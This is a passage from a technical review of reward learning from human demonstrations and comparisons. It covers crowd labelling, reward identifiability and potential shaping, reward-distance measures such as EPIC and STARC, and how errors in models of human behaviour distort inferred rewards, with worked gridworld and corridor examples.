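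In one image of the agent that Metcalf and colleagues trained to walk using human labels, both feet are off the ground, which by the dictionary makes the movement a run. In the images of the running agent, it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground. The crowd may therefore have taught the two gaits the wrong way round, so the human-trained agents may have missed the dictionary's standard as well as the benchmark's. A better test would show the finished agents to new people who don't know which labels each agent learned from, and ask them which one stands, walks or runs better. Palan and colleagues had people judge their trained robots in roughly this way, but they compared two learning methods, not two sources of labels.

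Another problem is that a majority of 50 people is much more reliable than one person. Suppose each person picks the better clip 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of 50 is then right 92% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties, while a single user training a robot at home is right 60% of the time. A majority can also amplify errors. If people share a misconception and 60% of them pick the wrong clip, the majority will be wrong 92% of the time, and its labels will vary much less than one person's, which makes the error harder to detect. Metcalf and colleagues' results are therefore much stronger evidence about crowds than about individuals.

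Collecting labels from a crowd is also expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 answers take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. At that rate, having one person label 1,000 pairs costs about $7, and collecting 50 labels for each pair costs $360.

At the other extreme, researchers sometimes label the comparisons themselves. Christiano and colleagues provided the labels used to train the hopper to do backflips, the cheetah to run on one leg (800 labels), and a car in Enduro to stay level with the traffic (about 1,300). Lee and colleagues also provided labels for PEBBLE. Neither set of results shows how many labels a newcomer would need to provide.

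Researchers mostly use synthetic labels to decide which of two methods is better. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Metcalf and colleagues tested whether human labels would lead to the same decision, because each team used a single learning method. For demonstrations, the source changed the ranking of methods in the experiments with the Adroit hand and the can-moving robot arm. For comparisons, the closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose ranking of four methods depended on the task and on where the errors occurred. A researcher who tests only with the perfect labeller, or only with random mistakes, could easily pick a method that does worse with people.

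Two of the 2026 papers compare methods using feedback from real people. R4 beat the earlier rating method with both simulated and human ratings, and VOTP beat the learner without generated labels both in simulation and on the robot arm. But one comparison covers only two tasks and the other only 20 attempts per method, and in each the researchers' own method won.

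## What it means for an inferred reward to be correct

The experiments so far use different standards to evaluate learned rewards. Knox and colleagues measured how well a learned reward predicted people's held-out answers, Palan and colleagues compared the learned weights with the true ones, and most others measured the true return of an agent trained on the learned reward. Another possible standard is whether the learned reward ranks behaviours in the same order as the true reward.

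These standards can conflict even in a task with one decision. Suppose a demonstrator stands one step from a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1 and lava worth 0, and reaching any of them ends the episode. With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator picks the goal 84% of the time, the waypoint 11% and the lava 4%.

| Learned reward (goal, waypoint, lava) | Predicts human choices | Matches the true numbers | Ranks the three squares correctly | Trained agent goes to the goal |
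|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30, 10, 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 0, 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 0, and 0.05 for each step spent waiting | Nearly, for short clips | Nearly | Yes | No |

The second reward predicts that the demonstrator almost never misses the goal. The last one is wrong by 0.05 per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth $0.05/0.01 = 5$, so the agent never moves. A test on held-out comparisons would barely reveal this, because the error adds at most 0.25 over a five-step clip, which turns a 50% prediction into 56%.

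When outcomes depend on chance, even a perfect ranking of individual trajectories can lead to the wrong policy. In the earlier gamble, for example, the ranking is the same whether the prize is 11 or 9.

### Rewards that no data can separate

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the data it would eventually produce. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards give the same result for the intended use, such as the same optimal policy.

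The best-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. In an example grid of four squares, A and B are in the top row, with C and G below them. The agent starts at A, every move succeeds, and entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Here $\gamma = 0.9$, and the potential is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

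| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| A to C | 0 | 0 |
| B to G | 10 | 5 |
| C to G | 10 | 10 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 |

Under the true reward, both routes from A to G have a return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Under the shaped reward, the route through B has a return of $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, and the route through C still has 9. An agent can't increase its return by going back and forth between A and B, because it gains 4.5 on the way to B and loses $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ on the way back. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies, although someone reading the shaped one might think the designer wanted the agent to visit B.

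### What demonstrations leave undetermined

As in the corridor, a demonstrator who always acts optimally doesn't reveal how bad the other actions are. In the four-square grid, the reward for stepping back from B to A could be −5 or −5,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that one can assign any value to each state, as long as the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less. The demonstrations constrain the reward even less in states the demonstrator never visits.

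A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more, because costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that remain possible if the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equations:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy and $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly. For example, setting $v$ to zero gives the log-probabilities that AIRL learns before it splits its function in two.

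The 8×4 grid of Hong and colleagues has 32 squares and five actions, so there are 160 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy provides only four independent numbers per square, or 128 in total. That leaves 32 numbers undetermined, one for each square.

All of this assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator makes mistakes. An unknown bias would allow still more reward functions.

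### What comparisons leave undetermined

In theory, comparisons can remove this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible move if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known $\beta$ and compare clips of any length. With $\beta = 1$, for example, labellers should prefer a clip with a single move worth 1 to an empty clip 73% of the time, so we can calculate the move's reward from how often they prefer it.

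Researchers usually ask people to compare clips of equal length, rather than a clip with nothing, and as described earlier, these comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every step. Comparing only complete episodes leaves even more rewards indistinguishable. In the four-square grid, both routes have a return of 9 under both the true reward and the shaped one, so labellers would split evenly between the routes under either reward. Comparing single moves would distinguish the two rewards, because labellers would prefer the move from A to B over the move from A to C 99% of the time under the shaped reward and 50% of the time under the true one.

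A labeller who never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward than one who makes Boltzmann errors, because perfect answers show only the order of the clips. Doubling every reward preserves that order, and in some tasks so do other changes that preserve the order of the individual rewards and keep zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues also consider asking labellers to choose between gambles, such as one episode for certain or an even chance of two others. Unlimited answers to such questions would leave only three things undetermined: the reward's scale, the rewards of moves the agent can never reach, and potential shaping that assigns the same potential to every starting state.

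These results assume that people judge clips by partial return. If people judge by regret instead, a learner that assumes partial return learns the advantage function rather than the reward, no matter how many comparisons it gets.

### Changing the environment

The shaped reward in the four-square grid is harmless as long as it depends on where the agent lands. But many learners store rewards by state and action, and these would assign 4.5 to moving right from A whether or not the agent reaches B.

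Suppose the floor at A becomes slippery, so that moving right fails 90% of the time and leaves the agent at A. Going through C still has a true return of 9, but repeatedly trying to go through B until it works has a true return of only 4.7. An agent trained on the stored reward still chooses B, because that reward gives it 4.5 for every failed attempt, making the expected return about 26.

Rawat and Rust explain that different rewards can predict the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities but different behaviour under another.

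Making the reward depend on the landing square doesn't solve the problem on its own. In the original grid, nobody moves right from A and stays at A, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward for doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit the training environment perfectly and still have any expected value for actions whose effects have changed. The proof doesn't apply to rewards that ignore where the agent lands. Restricting the reward in this way, as AIRL does, rules out many alternative rewards, but it helps only if the true reward has the same form.

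Demonstrations on the slippery floor would expose the error, because a person who wants to reach G would mostly go through C. More demonstrations from the original grid wouldn't expose it. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. In the 8×4 grid, two environments provide 256 independent probabilities for the 160 unknown rewards, which is enough if the two sets aren't redundant.

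Observing experts with two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward up to an additive constant. A researcher could change the discount factor by telling players that the game may end at random after each step. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that watching experts can't reveal the constant in either case, because adding it never changes the best policy in tasks that go on forever.

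A second environment doesn't always help, though. If every route in both grids crosses the same number of muddy squares, no demonstration or comparison shows how bad mud is. Larian and colleagues prove that ambiguity remains whenever the possible routes in one environment don't differ in all the features that matter elsewhere. They give an example of two gridworlds where a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

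They therefore wrote a program that selects environments for teaching. The program is given the true reward and repeatedly adds the environment that rules out the most remaining possible rewards, then selects feedback within the chosen environments. In each run they generated 50 gridworlds of 6×6 squares and kept ten for testing. Policies planned on the learned reward had no loss on the ten test grids, whereas the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to substantial losses.

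The program used an average of 4.3 environments for demonstrations and 6.3 for comparisons, slightly fewer than random selection did, so the gain came from choosing better examples. A human teacher would need to know which environments are informative, and Larian and colleagues assume the teacher makes no mistakes.

### Measuring the error

In simulated tasks, researchers can compare the learned reward with the benchmark reward. The simplest measure is parameter error, such as the difference between the weights or the cosine similarity that Palan and colleagues used. Parameter error can be large even when the differences are harmless. In the four-square grid, the two rewards for moving from A to B differ by 4.5, though the optimal policies are identical. It can also be small when a difference is harmful, like the 0.05 for waiting. The weights of two neural networks aren't comparable, because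 very different weights can compute the same function.

EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, ignores shaping, scale and constants. Gleave and others introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It works as follows:

1. Choose a distribution over states and one over actions, and draw states $S$ and $S'$ and an action $A$ from them independently.
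2. Convert each reward function to a standard form:
$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$
3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over randomly drawn transitions.
4. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. The conversion in step 2 removes shaping because the potentials cancel when each reward is compared with the average reward for leaving $s$ and for leaving $s'$. The correlation in step 3 doesn't depend on the rewards' scale or on added constants.

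The move from A to B in the four-square grid illustrates the conversion. Suppose all squares are equally likely, any jump into G from another square gives 10, and the true reward for leaving G is 0. The average true reward is 2.5 for leaving A or B and 1.875 overall, so the converted reward is

$$0 + 0.9 \times 2.5 - 2.5 - 0.9 \times 1.875 \approx -1.94.$$

With the shaped reward, the averages are 3.625 for A, −1.375 for B and 1.75 overall:

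$$4.5 + 0.9 \times (-1.375) - 3.625 - 0.9 \times 1.75 \approx -1.94.$$

This calculation includes a jump from A straight to G, which is impossible in the grid. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this reason. The training data contains no such transitions, so a learned reward's values there are unreliable, but they still affect the distance. EPIC also gives no extra weight to errors that an agent can exploit. For example, a reward of 0.05 for waiting barely changes the correlation.

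Performance loss is the true return that an agent gives up by following a policy trained on the learned reward. It measures what most users care about, but only for one environment and the policy that training happens to find. The loss can be low even when the learned reward is badly wrong, like the one in the opening table that ranks lava above the waypoint.

Baur and colleagues report both measures for their gridworlds, scoring policies on the same 0-to-100 scale as before. In the cliff grid, the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback together produced a policy that scored 100, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.481, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.54 between the two rewards.

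The two measures can also rank methods differently. In the sparse grid, comparisons with ratings had the smallest distance of any combination, 0.380, but scored 82.3, while demonstrations with stop signals scored 100 at a distance of 0.442. The cliff grid has a similar discrepancy, although Baur and colleagues write that such discrepancies occur only in the sparse grid. In the cliff grid, demonstrations with stop signals scored 99.2 at a distance of 0.626, while demonstrations with comparisons scored 80.1 at 0.533.

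The most direct way to test whether a reward is reusable is to hold it fixed, change the environment and train a new policy. Baur and colleagues increased slipping in two gridworlds, changed the limb proportions of the two-part pendulum, and strengthened gravity and wind in Lunar Lander. In the gridworlds and with the pendulum, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback held up better than most rewards learned from one kind. In Lunar Lander, rewards learned from demonstrations alone held up well, while a policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations did badly.

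Such a test covers only the changes that the researchers thought of, and it too needs a control run on the true reward.

### Returning a set of rewards

Instead of picking one reward, a learner can keep every reward that is consistent with the demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. The user declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return. The feasible set is

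$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{ r : \max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k \big\},$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions, which fixes their scale. Each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

This can work better than pooling the demonstrations. For example, suppose a route has two junctions, and at each one the good turn is worth 1 more than the bad turn. (The example ignores discounting and the rule about scale.) One demonstrator knows which turn is good only at the first junction, and the other only at the second, so each takes one good turn and one bad one. In the pooled data, each of the two turns at a junction appears half the time, so maximum-entropy inference rates them equally.

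The unknown advantages of the good turns are $x$ and $y$. With both limits set to 1, Kim and colleagues' method rules out values above 1, because the demonstrator who misses that turn would then lose more than the limit. The remaining values include the true ones, $x = y = 1$, but also $x = y = 0$, under which the choice of turn makes no difference, and $x = -1$, $y = 0$, under which the bad turn is better at the first junction.

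Kim and colleagues select a reward from the set by maximising the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy known to be worse. Against a baseline that takes both bad turns, the lead is $(x+y)/2$, so the method picks $x = y = 1$. They suggest using a random policy if no better baseline is available, but in this example a random policy does exactly as well as the demonstrators on average, so it can't be used to choose a reward.

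One test of the method used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that can teleport the agent. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error score was how far the truly optimal policy's return fell below the best possible return, with both measured under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum-entropy learner's error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When later demonstrators knew more portals than earlier ones, the method's error fell to 0.002, compared with 0.330 for maximum entropy.

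A reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect 0 on this score because it makes every policy optimal. Selecting rewards by their lead over a baseline makes that outcome unlikely, but measuring the true return of an agent trained on the learned reward would have been a more convincing test. If the declared limits are too strict, the set may also exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know the limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

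### Rewards and beliefs

The results above assume that demonstrators know how the environment works. If they may be mistaken, their choices reflect both what they want and what they believe. Suppose the person in the earlier corridor thinks the path to the goal is open with probability $q$. If they head for the goal on eight of ten trips, then $0.81\,q\,\theta \approx 2.39$. A reward of 2.95 with $q = 1$ fits this, and so does a reward of 5.89 with $q = 0.5$.

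In the 8×4 grid, a demonstrator's beliefs about where each action leads consist of 5,120 unknown probabilities, while the policy still provides only 128 numbers. Rawat and Rust describe the assumptions economists use to make up for the missing information. The most common is rational expectations, which holds that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, so the learner can estimate those beliefs from recorded transitions. Economists often assume that they know the discount factor too.

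The remaining ambiguity is one number per state, so knowing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state resolves it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers could stop at any time, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to 0. An incorrect anchor is hard to detect because the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may be wrong.

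One can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Another study they describe assumed that professional tennis players get a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. Inferring rewards and beliefs together requires assumptions about both, or observations in which one of them changes in a known way.

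### Using the reward only where it was learned

If the environment never changes and the only aim is a good policy, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, nearly all the data sources they study contain enough information to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is error-free comparisons, which may not provide enough information when outcomes depend on chance.

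This guarantee covers the case in which a reward function offers the least advantage over a copied policy. The guarantee no longer applies after even a small change, such as moving from a simulator to a real robot whose joints have slightly more friction. Rawat and Rust take a more optimistic view than the worst-case proofs suggest, citing work showing that some predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward that fits the data. A user can therefore check whether a particular prediction depends on which of those rewards is used.

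The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, a correct human model and training that finds the best policy. Reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies. With the reward of 3 for the goal, 0 for the waypoint and 1 for lava, an agent that never learns to reach the goal goes to the lava instead, because lava has the next-highest reward.

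## Errors in the model of human behaviour

In the corridor, a waypoint one step away gives 1 and a goal three steps away gives an unknown reward $\theta$. Eight of ten trips go to the goal, from which a learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 per step infers $\theta \approx 2.95$. Suppose the demonstrator is in fact much less patient and discounts by 0.5. The goal is then worth only $0.25\,\theta$ to them when they choose, so the same ten trips imply

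$$0.25\,\theta - 1 = \ln 4, \qquad \theta \approx 9.55.$$

Moving the goal would expose the mistake. With the goal five steps away, the learner's model predicts that 72% of trips will end there, but the true figure is 40%. More trips with the goal in its original place wouldn't expose it, because the model already predicts the 80% exactly.

The harm this does depends on the agent's environment. In the original corridor, an agent that plans with a discount of 0.9 walks to the goal under either estimate. If the goal is 15 steps away, the agent with $\theta = 2.95$ chooses the waypoint instead, while one with $\theta = 9.55$ still heads for the goal.

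Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the demonstrator takes a risky path because they wrongly think it is safe, a learner that knows the risk will overestimate the goal's reward.

No model of human behaviour is exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether a slightly wrong model always leads to a slightly wrong reward, and found one pessimistic result and one optimistic one.

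### Small model errors that cause large reward errors

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's actual policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the learner's model predicts for the same reward. The unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 when the two policies agree, and it is large when the person often does things the model considers nearly impossible. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

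Hong and colleagues prove a pessimistic result for tasks with continuous actions. It holds for any recorded demonstrations, any human model and any limit on the divergence between the model and the person, however small. There is always a possible person who stays within that limit in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest possible.

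A single decision illustrates the trick behind the theorem. A person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so a $\theta$ near 0 favours low numbers and a $\theta$ near 1 favours high ones. The only recorded choice is $a = 1$, so the learner infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But suppose $\theta$ is actually close to 0, and the person behaves as the model predicts except that they are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a minute band around 1. If the band is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number inside it only about three times in 10,000, and the divergence between the model and their actual behaviour is about 0.006 nats. Yet the probability per unit of length is higher within the band than anywhere else, which makes 1 the "most likely" choice in the theorem's sense.

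Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk would have to affect exactly the recorded actions, which would then be a poor sample of what the person usually does.

An ordinary quirk can also cause a large error. Suppose someone in the corridor has $\theta \approx 18.3$. The Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ predicts that they choose the waypoint once in a million trips. If they also press the wrong key once in a thousand trips, a learner that doesn't allow for key slips infers $\theta \approx 9.8$. The divergence is again about 0.006 nats, and the squared error is about 73. The learner estimates the size of a reward from how rare the mistakes are, so when real mistakes are much rarer than key slips, the estimate depends almost entirely on the slips.

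### A bound on the reward error

The optimistic half is a bound on the average reward error, which needs two assumptions. One is that the reward is identifiable. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong but treat ambiguity as a separate problem. The other is strong log-concavity. If one plots the log-probability of any action against $\theta$, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as some fixed constant $c > 0$ requires:

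$$\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2} \log \pi(a \mid s; \theta) \le -c.$$

The likelihood then has one peak, and its logarithm falls away from the peak at least as fast as a parabola. Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[ D(s) \big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and the average on the right runs over the states the person visits. If the divergence halves, so does the limit on the squared error.

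With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss of the learner's model on the demonstrations.

1. The learner chooses the $\tilde\theta$ with the lowest loss.
2. Because of the bend, the loss at the true value is higher by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$.
3. No model can have a lower loss than the person's own policy, and the learner's model at $\theta^*$ exceeds that minimum by exactly the average divergence.
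4. The difference in step 2 is therefore at most the average divergence, which gives the bound.

(Hong and colleagues prove it differently. Their last step drops a term on the grounds that it can't be negative, but in the corridor with the impatient demonstrator it is about −0.28. The argument above avoids that term, and it needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, while they assume it for the person's policy as well.)

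For the impatient demonstrator, the true reward is 9.55. At that reward the learner's model predicts that only 0.12% of trips go to the waypoint, but 20% do. The divergence is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.9988} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.0012} \approx 0.85 \text{ nats},$$

and the squared error is $(9.55 - 2.95)^2 \approx 44$.

To apply the bound we need $c$, which can't be larger than the smallest curvature of the log-probability over all the candidates. In the corridor this curvature is $0.81^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of going to the goal. It is 0.105 at $p = 0.8$, but if the candidates run from 1 to 10, it falls to about 0.00054 at $\theta = 10$, where $p$ is 99.9%. The bound then limits the squared error to $2 \times 0.85 / 0.00054 \approx 3{,}100$. The squared difference between two candidates in this range can't exceed 81, so the bound gives no information. If $\theta$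 has no upper limit, no positive $c$ exists, and the assumption fails.

Log-concavity can also fail because a preference changes direction twice. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid in which going up from the centre is the best move if $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The person chooses "up" with a probability proportional to $\exp(\max(\theta, 10-\theta))$. Therefore $\theta = 2$ and $\theta = 8$ explain the choice equally well, and a slight error in modelling another choice could move the estimate from one to the other.

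They also bound the divergence itself for two biases. One is myopia, which they model as a discount factor that is too low. The other is the illusion of control, in which people underestimate chance. A person under this illusion might in effect raise each outcome's probability to a power and rescale, so that squaring turns a 70–30 split into roughly 84–16. For wrong beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most

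$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ the largest total error in the believed probabilities for any action. Their gridworld has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, which makes the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ 75,000. Someone who thinks the chance of slipping is 20% instead of 30% has $\Delta_P = 0.2$, so the formula allows a divergence of 15,000 nats. The formula shows that the divergence shrinks to zero with the bias, but it is far too loose to predict the size of an error.

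### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

The experiments are more informative about the size of the reward error. In three gridworlds, Hong and colleagues made the simulated demonstrator either overconfident or myopic and increased the bias step by step, while the learner still assumed an unbiased Boltzmann-rational person. Overconfident demonstrators headed for the goal past the lava, and myopic ones stopped at the waypoint. A small divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one always came with a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. In one grid, both the reward error and the divergence rose faster than in the others for the same mistake about slipping, so the divergence was a better guide to the reward error than the size of the mistake.

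In continuous Lunar Lander, the unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some demonstrators misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of power produces, so they stopped short of the pad. Others were half-trained policies. The relationship between divergence and reward error looked much the same as in the gridworlds.

Ten people played the discrete version of the game, which is easier to control by hand, and Hong and colleagues trained one policy by behaviour cloning on their pooled trajectories. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. A learner that assumes near-optimal flying would take such a crash as evidence about where the person wanted to land.

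The researchers then improved the learner's human model in stages. The model followed the cloned human policy with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As $\alpha$ rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell. In a second version, they kept the model near-optimal and mixed the two policies in the demonstrator instead, with similar results. They hope that better human models will also lead to better learned rewards in real problems.

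The experiments support this hope only weakly. Each task had a single unknown number with a narrow range. In the gridworlds, the true value was 3 and the candidates ran from 1 to 4, so the squared error could not exceed 4. The impatient demonstrator's value of 9.55 would have been outside that range.

The cloned policy also averages the behaviour of ten people. Suppose two people in the corridor both have $\theta = 9.55$, but one discounts by 0.5 and the other by 0.9. The first goes to the goal on 80% of trips and the second on 99.9%. An average policy goes there on 90% of trips, which is wrong for both of them. The experiment doesn't show how well a model of the average recovers one person's reward.

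A more serious limitation is that the model was improved by mixing in the true policy, which researchers don't have outside an experiment. A mixture that contains the true policy with probability $\alpha$ gives every human action at least $\alpha$ times its real probability, so the divergence can't exceed $-\ln\alpha$, however strangely the person behaves. That limit is 0.69 nats at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model is exactly right. Without the true policy, researchers might add myopia to a model of someone who actually misjudges gravity. Such a change can make the inferred reward less accurate even if it improves the model's predictions of behaviour, as Milli and Dragan showed.

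Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its assumptions fail could learn a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

### When every reward is unknown

The outlook is much gloomier if every combination of state, action and next state can have its own reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a human model as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into behaviour. The person actually behaves according to another function, $g$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

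$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. They call the model robust to this error if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, for instance because both rank all policies in the same order.

One of their lemmas gives an exact test. The model is robust only if the person behaves as the model would predict for some harmlessly altered version of the true reward. A wrong rationality coefficient passes, because it has the same effect as rescaling all the rewards. (In the corridor it did change the estimate, but only because the learner took the waypoint's reward of 1 as given.)

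Reward learning can fail when the model of the person uses the wrong discount factor. Potential shaping with the person's own discount factor leaves Boltzmann-rational behaviour unchanged, but it can change the ranking of policies for an agent with a different discount factor. In the four-square grid, suppose the agent starts at A, reaches G through either B or C, and can't turn back. The route through C gives rewards of 0 and then 10, for a discounted return of 5 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. The table gives three possible rewards for the route through B.

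| First move, second move | Value at discount 0.5 | Value at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| −5, 20 | 5 | 13 |

A person with a discount factor of 0.5 splits evenly between B and C in all three cases. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers from the even split that the routes are equally good at 0.9, which is true only in the first case. Evaluating the learned rewards at 0.5 doesn't correct the error. The learner might return rewards of 4.5 and 5 for the route through B, which make the two routes equal at 0.9, but at 0.5 the route through B is worth 7 and the route through C is worth 5.

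This analysis only classifies learned rewards as equivalent or not equivalent, so it doesn't distinguish slight errors from disastrous ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards instead. They first replace each reward with its smallest equivalent, which removes shaping and differences that average out over chance outcomes. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the distance between them. This STARC distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, and it is never more than 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in inverse reinforcement learning.

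They also criticise Hong and colleagues on three points. Parameter error is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ, as explained earlier. Most real problems violate the assumption of a unique best reward. Strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

These criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues' gridworld fixes every reward except the one at the goal, so the cases in the second and third rows of the table can't occur there. A wrong discount can only make the goal look better or worse than it is. Skalse and Abate's definitions allow for such restrictions, since the set of candidate rewards can be limited in advance. The general results apply more closely to a neural network that can give each state its own reward than to a system like DemPref, whose three or four hand-chosen features make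 it closer to Hong and colleagues' case. They also describe the worst case, so they don't show how large the error would be for a typical person.

Some errors concern the options a person was choosing between. Suppose the corridor has a hidden door to a second goal, and the demonstrator never noticed the door. A learner that counts the door among the options will infer that the demonstrator does not want the second goal. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and others, which found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic.

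### Separating bias from preference

Learning the human model from data along with the reward can't fix these errors by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann gave a general reason for this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Each row of the table below explains the corridor's eight trips out of ten equally well.

| Human model | Reward at the goal |
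|---|---|
| Usually picks the better option, discount 0.9 | 2.95 |
| Usually picks the better option, discount 0.5 | 9.55 |
| Usually picks the worse option, discount 0.9 | −0.48 |
| Goes to the goal on 80% of trips out of habit | Anything |

Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Here the simplest is probably the habit, because it describes only the behaviour. The true explanation has to contain a reward, a way of planning and a set of biases that together produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that one can't learn both the reward and the human model from a single dataset by choosing the pair that is simplest overall. The learner needs an assumption that the behaviour doesn't supply, such as that people don't systematically choose what they dislike.

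Data from several tasks can narrow the choice. Shah and others proposed in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks. Suppose we move the goal in the corridor, and the person goes to it on 80% of trips when it is three steps away and on 40% when it is five steps away. This rules out the plain habit. If we also know that the person discounts by a constant factor per step, we can calculate from the two percentages that the discount is 0.5 and $\theta$ is 9.55.

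Without that knowledge, the same two percentages have other possible explanations. A patient person with a discount of 0.9 who dislikes walking would produce them if $\theta$ were 4.33 and each step after the first reduced their reward by 0.56. An agent should perhaps correct for the first person's impatience, but it should respect the second person's dislike of walking. Observing trips from a third distance would distinguish the two, since from seven steps away the first person goes to the goal on 30% of trips and the second on 11%. But further explanations could fit the data from all three distances. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

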